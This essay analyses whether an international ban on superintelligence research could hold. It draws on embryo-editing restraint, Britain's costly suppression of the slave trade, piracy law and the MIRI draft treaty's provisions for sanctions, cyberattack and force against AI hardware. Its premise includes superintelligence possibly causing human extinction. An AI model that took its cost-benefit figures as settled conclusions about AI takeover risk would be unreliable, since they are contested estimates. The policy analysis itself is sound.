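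Researchers disagree about how much time there is for a moratorium before embryo editing is ready for clinical use. The three professional bodies think understanding the risks will take much more than a decade. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. Max Berry, co-founder of a biotechnology company, told a meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos within one to two years.

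Laboratory research is continuing. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA, whereas standard CRISPR cuts both. The embryos had no large deletions, but most were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same DNA. Mosaicism is a serious obstacle to clinical use because doctors can safely test only a few cells before implanting an embryo, and those cells may not match the rest. *Nature* published the study in September, and its first author said that many safety questions remained (IOCB Prague, *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, 2026).

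Egli's team implanted no embryos and broke no law. But Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories. Chinese groups had been base-editing embryos since 2017. The firm limit is on implantation, and research can come very close to it without producing a child. AI development has no equally clear final step, because a model could be dangerous as soon as it is trained, even before anyone releases it.

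### The 14-day limit

Peers who want Britain to act early on superintelligence often cite the Warnock committee, which the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 1984 the committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Research must stop sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, the line of cells that shows where the body will form. Once the streak appears, the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to enforce, and said that "everyone can count up to 14" (BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

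In the January debate on superintelligence, Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years earlier, and that governments had not followed it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites Britain's IVF standards as proof that Britain can regulate a powerful technology before it has fully arrived.

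The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for three decades. Hunt's figure of two days for how long embryos could be grown in Warnock's time is too low, since the IVF pioneers had reached five or six days by 1971, but 14 days was still far off. Two laboratories first came close enough to the limit in 2016 that they had to destroy embryos to obey it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day limit. Britain's fertility regulator has since recommended extending the legal limit, to 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The legal limit was still 14 days in early December 2026.

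Scientists can now also study early development without embryos, by using stem cells to grow structures that mimic an embryo's early stages. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that these models fall outside Britain's current rules. This gap in the 1990 Act is much like the one that cloning exposed in 2001.

Like the 14-day rule, the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP sets a simple numerical limit that inspectors can check. But Warnock set her limit well before scientists could reach it, while AI developers passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP years ago.

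### Why restraint has held

Weak demand is probably the most important reason. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic screen their IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing helps most when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that couples in this position account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. There are more such couples elsewhere, with perhaps 200 in India for one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. This is still a small market, and cloning would serve even fewer people.

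Demand for enhancement could be much larger. At the Berkeley meeting, Berry showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement", and said that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. One of the meeting's organisers hopes that a more intelligent generation could keep AI from destroying the world. But intelligence depends on a great many genes and on upbringing, and nobody has shown that editing could raise it. AI companies, by contrast, already have paying customers, and armed forces want the advantage that better AI could bring.

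Professional sanctions also work better in biology than in AI. An embryo researcher usually needs a university post, ethics approval, donors and a journal willing to publish, and colleagues can withhold all of these. He Jiankui lost his university post and went to prison. Much frontier AI research takes place inside companies that pay people to advance it and need no journal's approval, so an engineer shunned by academics could keep a very good salary. AI researchers could still create their own norm by refusing to work on superintelligence, but enough of them would have to refuse that companies could not replace them with other people or with AI.

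Embryo research also depends on outside funding, but this gives governments only limited control. For three decades, Congress has barred federal funding for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. Egli's group got its money elsewhere, including from a Czech institute and an IVF testing company. According to Scientific American, privately funded projects like this one are not legally required to undergo ethical review, though universities generally require it. By withholding federal money, the government therefore also gave up some of its oversight. Frontier AI companies depend even less on public grants than embryo researchers do.

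Producing a cloned or gene-edited baby is hard to do without a fertility clinic. Doctors must collect the eggs, implant the embryo and care for the pregnancy, and they risk their licences by doing so. Frontier AI training similarly relies on large data centres, but a small team can test new algorithms without one.

The product is also a child, and a company could hardly sell such a service without attracting attention. But the twins whose genes He Jiankui edited look like other children, and only a DNA test could reveal the edits. A discreet clinic might already have produced other edited children. A secretly trained AI model would be at least as hard to spot, and its owner could copy it in minutes, whereas an edited gene takes a generation to pass on.

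### How much scientists gave up

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, cited human cloning and germline modification as technologies that society had already paused, and argued that it could do the same with AI. The history partly supports this. After Dolly the sheep, scientists cloned dogs, horses and, in 2018, monkeys, so technical failure alone does not explain the lack of human clones. Biologists have also stopped work they badly wanted to do. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows laboratories complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

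A counterargument is that scientists gave up little in the cloning and germline cases. They kept nearly all the research, including experiments on human embryos, and gave up only the final step of creating a child, which was dangerous for the child and useful to few parents. David Barrett, who heads one of the bodies behind the 2025 call for a moratorium, said there was "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing. By contrast, an AI company that stopped frontier training would give up its main source of future income, and the MIRI draft would also stop much of the research.

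This reply may understate the sacrifice, because the bans have probably kept the techniques immature and demand low. Few investors will pay to perfect a procedure that clinics are forbidden to offer. An early ban could have the same effect on superintelligence if it kept companies and customers from coming to depend on it. But investors have already put enormous sums into frontier AI, and these systems are useful long before they reach superintelligence, whereas embryo editing has no profitable intermediate stage.

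## The cost of giving up a profitable activity

Nobody was making money from cloned or edited babies when governments outlawed them, but British merchants were making a great deal from slavery in 1807. Sugar grown by enslaved people in the British West Indies was worth about 4 per cent of Great Britain's national income in 1805–06. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national output between 1975 and 1996.

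About 5,000 Britons also died, most of them from disease while serving off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape equated this to about 55,000 deaths in a country with the population of the United States in the late 1990s.

### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape divide the economic cost into eight parts.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---:|
| Slave trading and sales of goods to slavers | 0.55% |
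| Exports lost to the West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar in British shops | 0.24% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports lost to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Customs duties not collected | 0.08% |
| Enforcement (navy, diplomacy and courts) | 0.05% |
| **Total as printed** | **1.78%** |
| **Actual sum of the eight rows** | **1.95%** |

The difference of 0.17 equals the figure for exports lost to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have omitted that row from the total because it overlaps with the supplies sold to slave traders, but their notes do not explain the gap. Both totals are a little under 2 per cent. The table cites a 1999 work by Kaufmann and Pape that is missing from their list of references.

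Enforcement was a tiny part of this cost. Lost business in the slave trade, exports and sugar shipping makes up about three-quarters of the total of the table's eight rows. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites 2 per cent of national income as the yearly cost of the campaign against the slave trade to Brazil. The table's figure for patrols and diplomacy is one-fortieth of that, though the citation could give the impression that Britain spent the full 2 per cent on them.

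The lost trade is also the hardest part to measure. A country that loses a market does not lose the full value of its sales there, because its workers, ships and capital can move to other business. If Kaufmann and Pape counted gross sales, they overstated the loss. History Reclaimed's *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), a campaigning pamphlet, cites the historian David Eltis's finding that Britain spent almost as much suppressing the trade in 1816–62 as it had earned in profits from it in the 47 years to 1807. Yet in the table the lost slave trade is worth eleven times the suppression effort. Both figures can be right only if profits were a small part of the trade's value, or if British slaving would have grown a great deal after 1807.

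*Imperial Measurement*, a book from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, estimates that slave-based sugar plantations added just under 2.5 per cent to the British economy at their peak. An average loss of 1.8 per cent for sixty years would be large by comparison, even though it includes other trades. The book argues that empire contributed little to British prosperity, and Lester (2024), in *Imperial Mismeasurement*, accuses it of distorting colonial history.

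The table already includes the £20 million that Parliament voted to slaveholders in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt of £800 million at about 225 per cent of national output, so £20 million was between 5 and 6 per cent of one year's output, or 0.09 per cent a year when spread over sixty years. Marginal Revolution notes that the government borrowed the money and finished repaying it only in 2015. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person, but Parliament was full of property owners who feared the precedent of abolition without compensation.

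High duties on foreign sugar protected planters in the British colonies, where slavery had been abolished, from competitors who used slaves. The duties cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, in total nearly three times the compensation paid to slaveholders. In 1846 Parliament voted to equalise the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that British consumers gained considerably from the increased trade with slave economies.

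In response, Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar and bought more slaves to do it. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 captives a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. Britain was paying its navy to stop slave ships while its demand for cheap sugar made slave voyages more profitable. Parliament voted to keep paying for the navy's patrols, but it did not preserve the high sugar prices that every household noticed.

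### Was slavery already in decline?

The table is based on the assumption that slavery would have remained profitable after 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued otherwise in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). In his view, slavery had helped to finance British industry, but the West Indian colonies had been declining since the American Revolution, and Britain abolished the slave trade for economic reasons. If he was right, much of the trade that Kaufmann and Pape count as a sacrifice would have disappeared anyway.

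In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Most specialists came to agree, and Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited. But in *Antislavery Debates*, Drescher (2011) lists several historians who still dissent, including Selwyn Carrington and David Beck Ryden.

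In an exchange in The New York Review of Books in January 2012, the economic historian Barbara Solow used Ryden's research to defend Williams. She wrote that London warehouses were full of sugar that nobody would buy and that the planters were asking Parliament for help. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, replied that Ryden found a decline only from the late 1790s to 1807 and often overlooked how the war with Napoleon affected exports. By 1806–07 Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic market's sugar and coffee than ever before.

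Davis's argument is stronger, at least on the cost. A glut lasting a few years would make little difference to an estimate covering sixty, and world demand for sugar kept rising. Competing slave economies more than tripled their output in the 35 years after Britain abolished its slave trade. Britain probably gave up a profitable business, though the size of the loss is much less certain than a figure of 1.78 per cent suggests.

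### What a superintelligence ban would forgo

Existing AI could mostly stay in use under a ban, as long as inspectors did not order its chips switched off. Many businesses are still learning how to use today's models, so the benefits could keep growing for some years.

The cost of halting AI improvement depends on where the law sets the limit. The MIRI draft's limit is so far below the largest training runs that developers would have to give up most improvements in general-purpose AI, including many that would fall far short of superintelligence. The American bill would let companies resume advanced development under licence once safety rules were in place, so its long-term cost could be much lower.

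Nobody can say with confidence what superintelligence itself would add. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) mentions nearly free clean energy and cures for cancer as possibilities. Jones, an economist at Stanford, had earlier modelled a case in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

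Most forecasts for the near future are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2030. The paper gives typical forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters as 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

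The gap of 0.5 to 0.8 points is a rough estimate of the gains the respondents expected from AI. It may be too high if the respondents were more optimistic than the agencies for other reasons, or too low if the agencies' forecasts already include some gains from AI.

At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over ten years, or about a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. He assumed that businesses would profitably use AI for only about 5 per cent of tasks in that time, which looks cautious given what AI agents can do now. Goldman Sachs had estimated in 2023 that AI could raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade.

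Investors are betting on large gains. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning to invest a combined total of more than $600 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. That is about half a per cent of world output, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts at $111 trillion.

This spending is a cost and should not be added to the income that a ban would forgo. If it stopped, the engineers, electricity and capital would eventually move to other uses. But a sudden halt could bankrupt companies that had borrowed to build data centres, and governments might have to compensate them to win their consent, as Britain compensated slaveholders. Britain's payment equalled 5 per cent of a year's output, and the same share of world output would be about $5.6 trillion.

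### Half a point of growth

Suppose that an economy would grow by 2.0 per cent a year with improving AI and by 1.5 per cent a year under a ban. The difference of half a point is the lower end of the gap in the survey. After *t* years, the ban would have reduced income by this fraction:

1 − (1.015 / 1.020)<sup>*t*</sup>

The loss is 1.5 per cent after three years and 1.9 per cent after four, so it passes Britain's average in the fourth year. After sixty years it is about a quarter. Incomes would still be 2.4 times today's, but without the ban they would be 3.3 times today's.

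The table varies the assumptions. Where existing AI keeps spreading, it supplies half of the half-point that the ban would otherwise cost.

| Case | First year above 1.8% | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 60 years | Average over 60 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent ban | 4th | 4.8% | 25.5% | 13.6% |
| Permanent ban, existing AI keeps spreading | 8th | 2.4% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Permanent ban, AI adds only 0.1 points a year | 19th | 1.0% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
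| Ten-year ban, no catching up | 4th | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Ten-year ban, existing AI keeps spreading, no catching up | 8th | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Ten-year ban, full catch-up by year 20 | 4th | 4.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

A permanent ban would cost more than Britain's campaign in every row of the table, even on Acemoglu's low estimate, because slower growth compounds. A ten-year ban could cost more or less than Britain paid, depending mainly on how far developers caught up afterwards. They could catch up fully, since they would have better chips and ten years of safety research to draw on, but they would also have lost ten years of experience in building large models.

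The second row probably understates the cost of a permanent ban. Today's models would stop adding to growth once businesses had adopted them wherever they were useful, and that would happen long before sixty years had passed. All these figures would be far too low if AI were about to transform the economy. If the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year without a ban, ten years of 2 per cent growth under a ban would leave incomes 53 per cent lower.

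### Shared losses and uncertain gains

Britain's rivals profited from abolition. In the 35 years that followed, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose sharply. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

A universal ban on superintelligence would change the relative positions of states less than a ban by one country would. Kaufmann and Pape note that under realism, the theory that states guard their power against rivals, a costly moral campaign would be possible only if every important military power joined and shared the costs equally. A ban that included the United States and China would meet the first condition but not fully meet the second, because the United States would give up its lead and some of its richest companies would lose their main prospect of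 growth. If the United States acted alone, it would be in much the same position as Britain when it abolished its slave trade in 1807.

Sharing the burden could also lead governments to argue over who was giving up too much. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone, and even facing foreign opposition, may have strengthened Britain's resolve by making the campaign a matter of national pride. An agreement requiring equal sacrifices would instead give each government a reason to keep checking what the others had given up.

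Britons also knew more about what they were giving up. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. They could estimate those lost sales from past orders. With superintelligence, both the gain and the danger are forecasts, so a government that doesn't want to give up the gain can dismiss the danger as speculation.

### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to catastrophe

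The most important loss from a halt may be lives rather than income. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that advanced AI could bring rapid medical progress, so delaying it would let people die whom it might have saved. He estimates the death toll of a ten-year delay at nearly a billion. He would not accept that delay to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points.

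Barnett's total looks too high. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so at the present rate a decade's delay would cost about 620 million lives even if AI could have prevented every death from the first day. But his method is useful for comparing the two sides. Annual deaths are about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. If AI would prevent a fraction *f* of them, a delay of *T* years saves more lives than it costs when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

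0.76 × *f* × *T* percentage points

For a ten-year delay, that is 7.6 points if AI would prevent every death and 0.76 points if it would prevent a tenth of them. The trade that Barnett rejects, a ten-year delay for one point, would therefore save lives on balance if AI prevented less than about 13 per cent of deaths during those years. The formula counts every death equally. Extinction would kill the young as well as the old, whereas most of the deaths that medicine might prevent are among the old. However, people whom AI saved from ageing might live for a very long time.

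Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to wide attention, reaches conclusions closer to Barnett's in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His models suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but this result depends on considering only people who are already alive. In an earlier essay, Bostrom argued that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the benefits of faster progress, because so many people could live in the future.

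Jones also leaves future generations out of his main calculations, but still finds a strong case for spending on safety. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per head of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk would be justified in most of the cases he considers, and the average across his simulations is more than 8 per cent.

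Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI is developed, so his result does not show that a ban is worthwhile. His earlier work found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes. But the value he places on life can be compared with the cost of a ban. At $10 million, a life is worth about 118 years of output per person, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1.2 years of income per person.

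The ten-year ban without catching up costs 2.7 years of income over sixty years, if future losses are discounted at about the economy's growth rate. It would need to cut existential risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worth that. If AI would also have prevented a tenth of deaths during the delay, the required cut rises to about 3 points. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. A 3-point cut would remove between about 30 and 60 per cent of that risk.

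The result depends heavily on the value placed on human life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites the American judge Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost $600 trillion, which is about 5.4 years of world output, or roughly $73,000 per living person. At that value, the ban would have to cut the risk by 49 percentage points to justify its economic cost alone. US agencies value a life at more than a hundred times that $73,000, though governments of poorer countries generally use lower values than US agencies do.

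Any of these calculations can favour a ban only if delay makes superintelligence safer. Barnett doubts that it would, arguing that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that stopping AI development would mostly interrupt this process. People survived accidents with those technologies and could learn from them, but Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think the first failure of a superintelligence could leave no one to do so. They are unsure how long the halt would need to last. They think about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough.

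## Enforcing a ban against outsiders: piracy and universal jurisdiction

States that joined a ban would still be in danger if someone built superintelligence in a country that had refused to join. Universal jurisdiction is the right of any state to punish certain crimes, wherever the offender comes from, and piracy is the oldest such crime. The Danish navy can arrest Somali pirates who attacked a Greek tanker, and a Danish court can try them. Supporters of a ban might hope to extend universal jurisdiction to people who build superintelligence.

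### The enemy of all mankind

According to Shearer's *Piracy* (2010), Cicero seems to have been the first to describe pirates as the enemies of all peoples. Later lawyers used the phrase *hostis humani generis*, "enemy of all mankind". In 1927 Judge Moore of the Permanent Court of International Justice explained that a pirate, as such an enemy, loses the protection of his flag and that any nation may capture and punish him, since no nation has the right or duty to police the high seas.

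The modern rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* reproduces the definition in Article 101, which covers:

- illegal violence, detention or plunder by the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft, for private ends, against another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or against any target in a place outside every state's jurisdiction
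- voluntarily helping to operate a ship or aircraft while knowing the facts that make it a pirate one
- inciting or intentionally facilitating any of these acts

Article 105 allows every state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people aboard and try them in its own courts. A state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable for any loss this causes. The same kind of attack in a country's territorial waters counts as armed robbery, and that country is mainly responsible for dealing with it.

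The definition excludes many acts that newspapers call piracy. In 1985, Palestinians boarded the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* as passengers, seized it and killed an American. They had attacked from inside the ship and for political ends, so governments did not treat the crime as piracy and wrote a new treaty to cover such cases. But "private ends" need not mean money. Shearer cites a 1986 Belgian court ruling that Greenpeace activists committed piracy against a Dutch ship they accused of polluting, because they were acting on a personal point of view.

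The UN's International Law Commission is now drafting more detailed articles on piracy. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, reported in July that under the draft, states would have to give their courts jurisdiction over piracy but would not have to use it. The draft also covers piracy by or against ships controlled by AI. It keeps the 1982 definition, including the requirements about place and private ends.

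### Why states tolerated universal jurisdiction

Governments usually resent foreign courts trying their citizens for acts committed elsewhere. *Implementing Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, by the legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich (2004), identified six features that made piracy an exception. The table compares piracy with the illicit development of superintelligence on these features.

| Piracy | Illicit superintelligence development |
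|---|---|
| All nations already treated it as a crime | No nation does yet |
| The definition was narrow and agreed | Proposed definitions differ |
| The penalty was death everywhere | Proposed penalties differ |
| Pirates were private persons who had refused a state's protection | Likely violators are states, or companies they protect |
| It happened on the high seas | Data centres stand on sovereign territory |
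| Pirates attacked ships of all nations | It would endanger all nations, if the warnings are right |

Only the last feature clearly applies to developing superintelligence. A treaty could establish the first three, at least among its members, but it could not change where data centres are or who protects them.

Kontorovich considers the pirates' private status perhaps the most important feature of piracy. A captain could easily obtain a letter of marque that made the same attacks legal. One who attacked without a letter had rejected his own government, which was unlikely to object when another country hanged him. An AI company with state funding and defence contracts is closer to a privateer than a pirate, and its government would object if foreign police arrested its engineers.

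A data centre on a ship would not fit the definition either, since training a model involves no violence against another vessel. On the high seas the country whose flag the ship flew would normally have sole authority over it. Foreign warships could board it if it flew no country's flag, but its owners could avoid that by registering it in a country outside the treaty.

Even for piracy, universal jurisdiction may have served national interests more than global justice. In a later article, *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, Kontorovich argues that universal jurisdiction spared prosecutors from proving a link to their own country, which probably existed but was hard to show because pirates disguised their nationality. If superintelligence threatened everyone, every state would have an interest in prosecuting its builders, but reaching them would be difficult.

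### Searching slave ships by consent

Britain faced this difficulty with the slave trade. During the Napoleonic Wars its navy could stop neutral ships to look for enemy goods, and British courts used that power against slavers. In 1810 they condemned an American ship, the *Amedie*. They treated the trade as contrary to justice and humanity unless the owner proved that his own country allowed it. The owner of a Swedish ship, the *Diana*, did prove this, and in 1813 the judge, Sir William Scott, returned the ship, saying that the courts did not mean to act as "legislators for the whole world".

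The navy lost its right of search when the war ended. In 1817 Scott ruled that it had acted unlawfully in stopping a French slaver, *Le Louis*, because in peacetime no nation could search another's ships on the high seas unless they were pirates. He recognised how much this would hinder abolition, but wrote that the difficulty "will not legalise measures that are otherwise illegal". *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure* (Brito, 2023) shows that British governments followed his ruling for decades and sought a right of search through treaties.

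The treaties that Britain made in 1817 with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands let each side search the other's ships. They created courts of mixed commission, to which each side appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots to choose which arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. The court could free the captives and auction the ship, but any criminal trial of the crew took place in their own country. Jenny Martinez, a law professor, writes in Boston Review that these courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. More than 500 of the cases came before the courts at Freetown in Sierra Leone, where the non-British judgeships were often vacant.

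Legal limits on the courts could be deadly for the captives. In 1833 the navy brought the *Maria da Gloria*, carrying 432 Africans, before the British and Brazilian court in Rio de Janeiro. The court decided that the ship was Portuguese and outside its jurisdiction, so the captors took it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The court there returned the ship to its owner, and it crossed the ocean a third time, to Bahia in Brazil. In all, 208 of the captives died, according to Richards (2020), in *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange*.

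France and the United States refused to join the mixed courts. France accepted mutual searches in the 1830s, provided that its own courts tried French ships. The United States had gone to war with Britain in 1812 partly because the Royal Navy stopped American ships and took sailors off them. When the British ambassador asked Secretary of State John Quincy Adams whether he could think of anything more odious than the slave trade, Adams replied that granting a right of search in peacetime would be worse, because it would be "making slaves of ourselves" (Allain's 2016 review of *Freedom of the Seas* recounts the exchange). The United States sent its own patrols instead, and accepted searches and joint courts only during the Civil War. Even governments that opposed the slave trade could object more strongly to foreign inspectors. Data centre inspections could meet the same objection, since the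 centres would hold secrets far more valuable than anything in a ship's papers.

The mixed courts had one advantage over the MIRI draft agreement in that an arbitrator broke ties, so they could always reach a decision. The draft's Executive Council could do nothing if the United States and China disagreed.

### Seizing Brazilian ships without consent

Britain sometimes acted alone when treaties failed. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and bring them before British courts. Portugal protested, and war seemed possible, but within three years Portugal had signed a stricter treaty.

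Britain and Brazil disagreed about when their arrangements for suppressing the slave trade would expire. In a treaty of 1826, Brazil had agreed that slave trading by its subjects would be "deemed and treated as piracy" from March 1830, and had accepted searches and mixed courts. In 1831 it argued that the courts were no longer needed because its ban was now complete. Britain replied that they would continue until 13 March 1845. On 12 March 1845, Brazil gave notice that this period was ending.

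The clause about piracy had no expiry date, and Britain relied on it to justify the Aberdeen Act that August, which gave British courts jurisdiction over Brazilian slavers. Brazil objected that the clause obliged it to punish its own subjects and gave Britain no authority over them. Martinez calls the British argument "creative", and Brazil's reading is more persuasive. Shearer explains that a country may call slave trading piracy in its own statutes, as Britain did, but that only piracy as defined in international law carries universal jurisdiction. A parliament that declared AI developers pirates would likewise gain no right to arrest them abroad.

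The Aberdeen Act nevertheless helped to close Brazil's market after British warships entered its harbours in 1850 and exchanged fire with a fort. This was possible because Brazil could not win a naval war with Britain, and because Britain let its treaty partners search British ships under the same rules, which made its demands easier to defend. Britain passed no such act against France or the United States.

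### Extradite or prosecute

Aircraft hijackers usually board as passengers and act for political ends, so they are not pirates in law. In the 1960s many escaped trial by landing in a country that had no jurisdiction or was unwilling to use it. The Hague convention of 1970 closed this gap among its members. It defines the offence as seizing or controlling an aircraft in flight by force, threat or intimidation, and covers attempts and accomplices.

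Suppose a Kenyan hijacks a Spanish airliner and later turns up in Norway. Spain has jurisdiction because the aircraft is registered there, and so does the country where it landed with the hijacker aboard. Norway has no connection with the crime, but it must either extradite the suspect or pass the case to its own prosecutors. Shearer calls this "quasi-universal" jurisdiction because a state needs some link to the crime or the suspect, even if it is only the suspect's presence on its territory.

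The model works poorly when a government protects the suspects. In 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyans with bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya was a party to a similar treaty on aircraft sabotage and claimed the right to investigate the suspects itself. The UN Security Council demanded their surrender and imposed sanctions, and Libya gave the two men up in 1999 for trial by a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. The court convicted one of them twelve years after the bombing, and a superintelligence project would probably be over in far less time than that.

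### Whom a treaty crime could reach

A crime modelled on hijacking could make it risky to work at a data centre in a country outside the treaty, though it would not shut the data centre down. Engineers and executives travel, own property abroad and have careers that may outlast one project. If most countries had to extradite or prosecute them, joining an illegal project could confine them to its host country for life. The MIRI draft would also have its members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, so an engineer who reported an illegal project would have somewhere to go.

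Chip traffickers are probably the easiest target. They depend on brokers, shippers and banks in several countries, and a treaty can define their offence precisely as moving listed chips without permission. "Developing superintelligence" is far harder to prove, since the evidence would be inside a hostile state and experts might disagree about what the system could do. Companies are harder to prosecute than individuals in some countries, because not every legal system recognises corporate crime. Fife's committee faced this difficulty with piracy and left it to national law.

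Arresting a well-connected executive can also start a dispute between states. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Within days China detained two Canadians. It denied that the cases were connected, but released them in September 2021 just as Meng was allowed to go home. Serving leaders are even better protected. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister while he was in office.

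Scher and colleagues suggest that states might expand the concept of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence at everyone's expense. This would take a large change in the law, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires such crimes to be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and most AI researchers believe they are doing something useful. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court.

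### What the MIRI draft would do about outsiders

The draft relies much more on pressure between states than on criminal trials. Its first tool is a rule that only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would have to keep such equipment from everyone else. This needs no jurisdiction over outsiders, since governments already control their own exports. It would work well as long as the main suppliers belonged to the treaty.

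Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop development in non-member countries. The draft would encourage, but not require, members to spy on such projects. A member under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

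Article XII sets out those actions, which members could take against one another as well as against outsiders. Members should normally try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force to destroy AI hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and end the action once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or try to change the target's government.

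Article XII is broader than the phrase "last resort" suggests. A member could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. A member with "credible evidence" could also act on its own judgment, because the Council would review the action only afterwards. The evidence need not show that anyone was close to superintelligence. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a level that developers passed years ago, could be enough. If the United States or China carried out the attack, the Council could apparently not condemn it without the attacker's own vote.

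### The objection under the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft invokes Article 51 and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require members to act pre-emptively.

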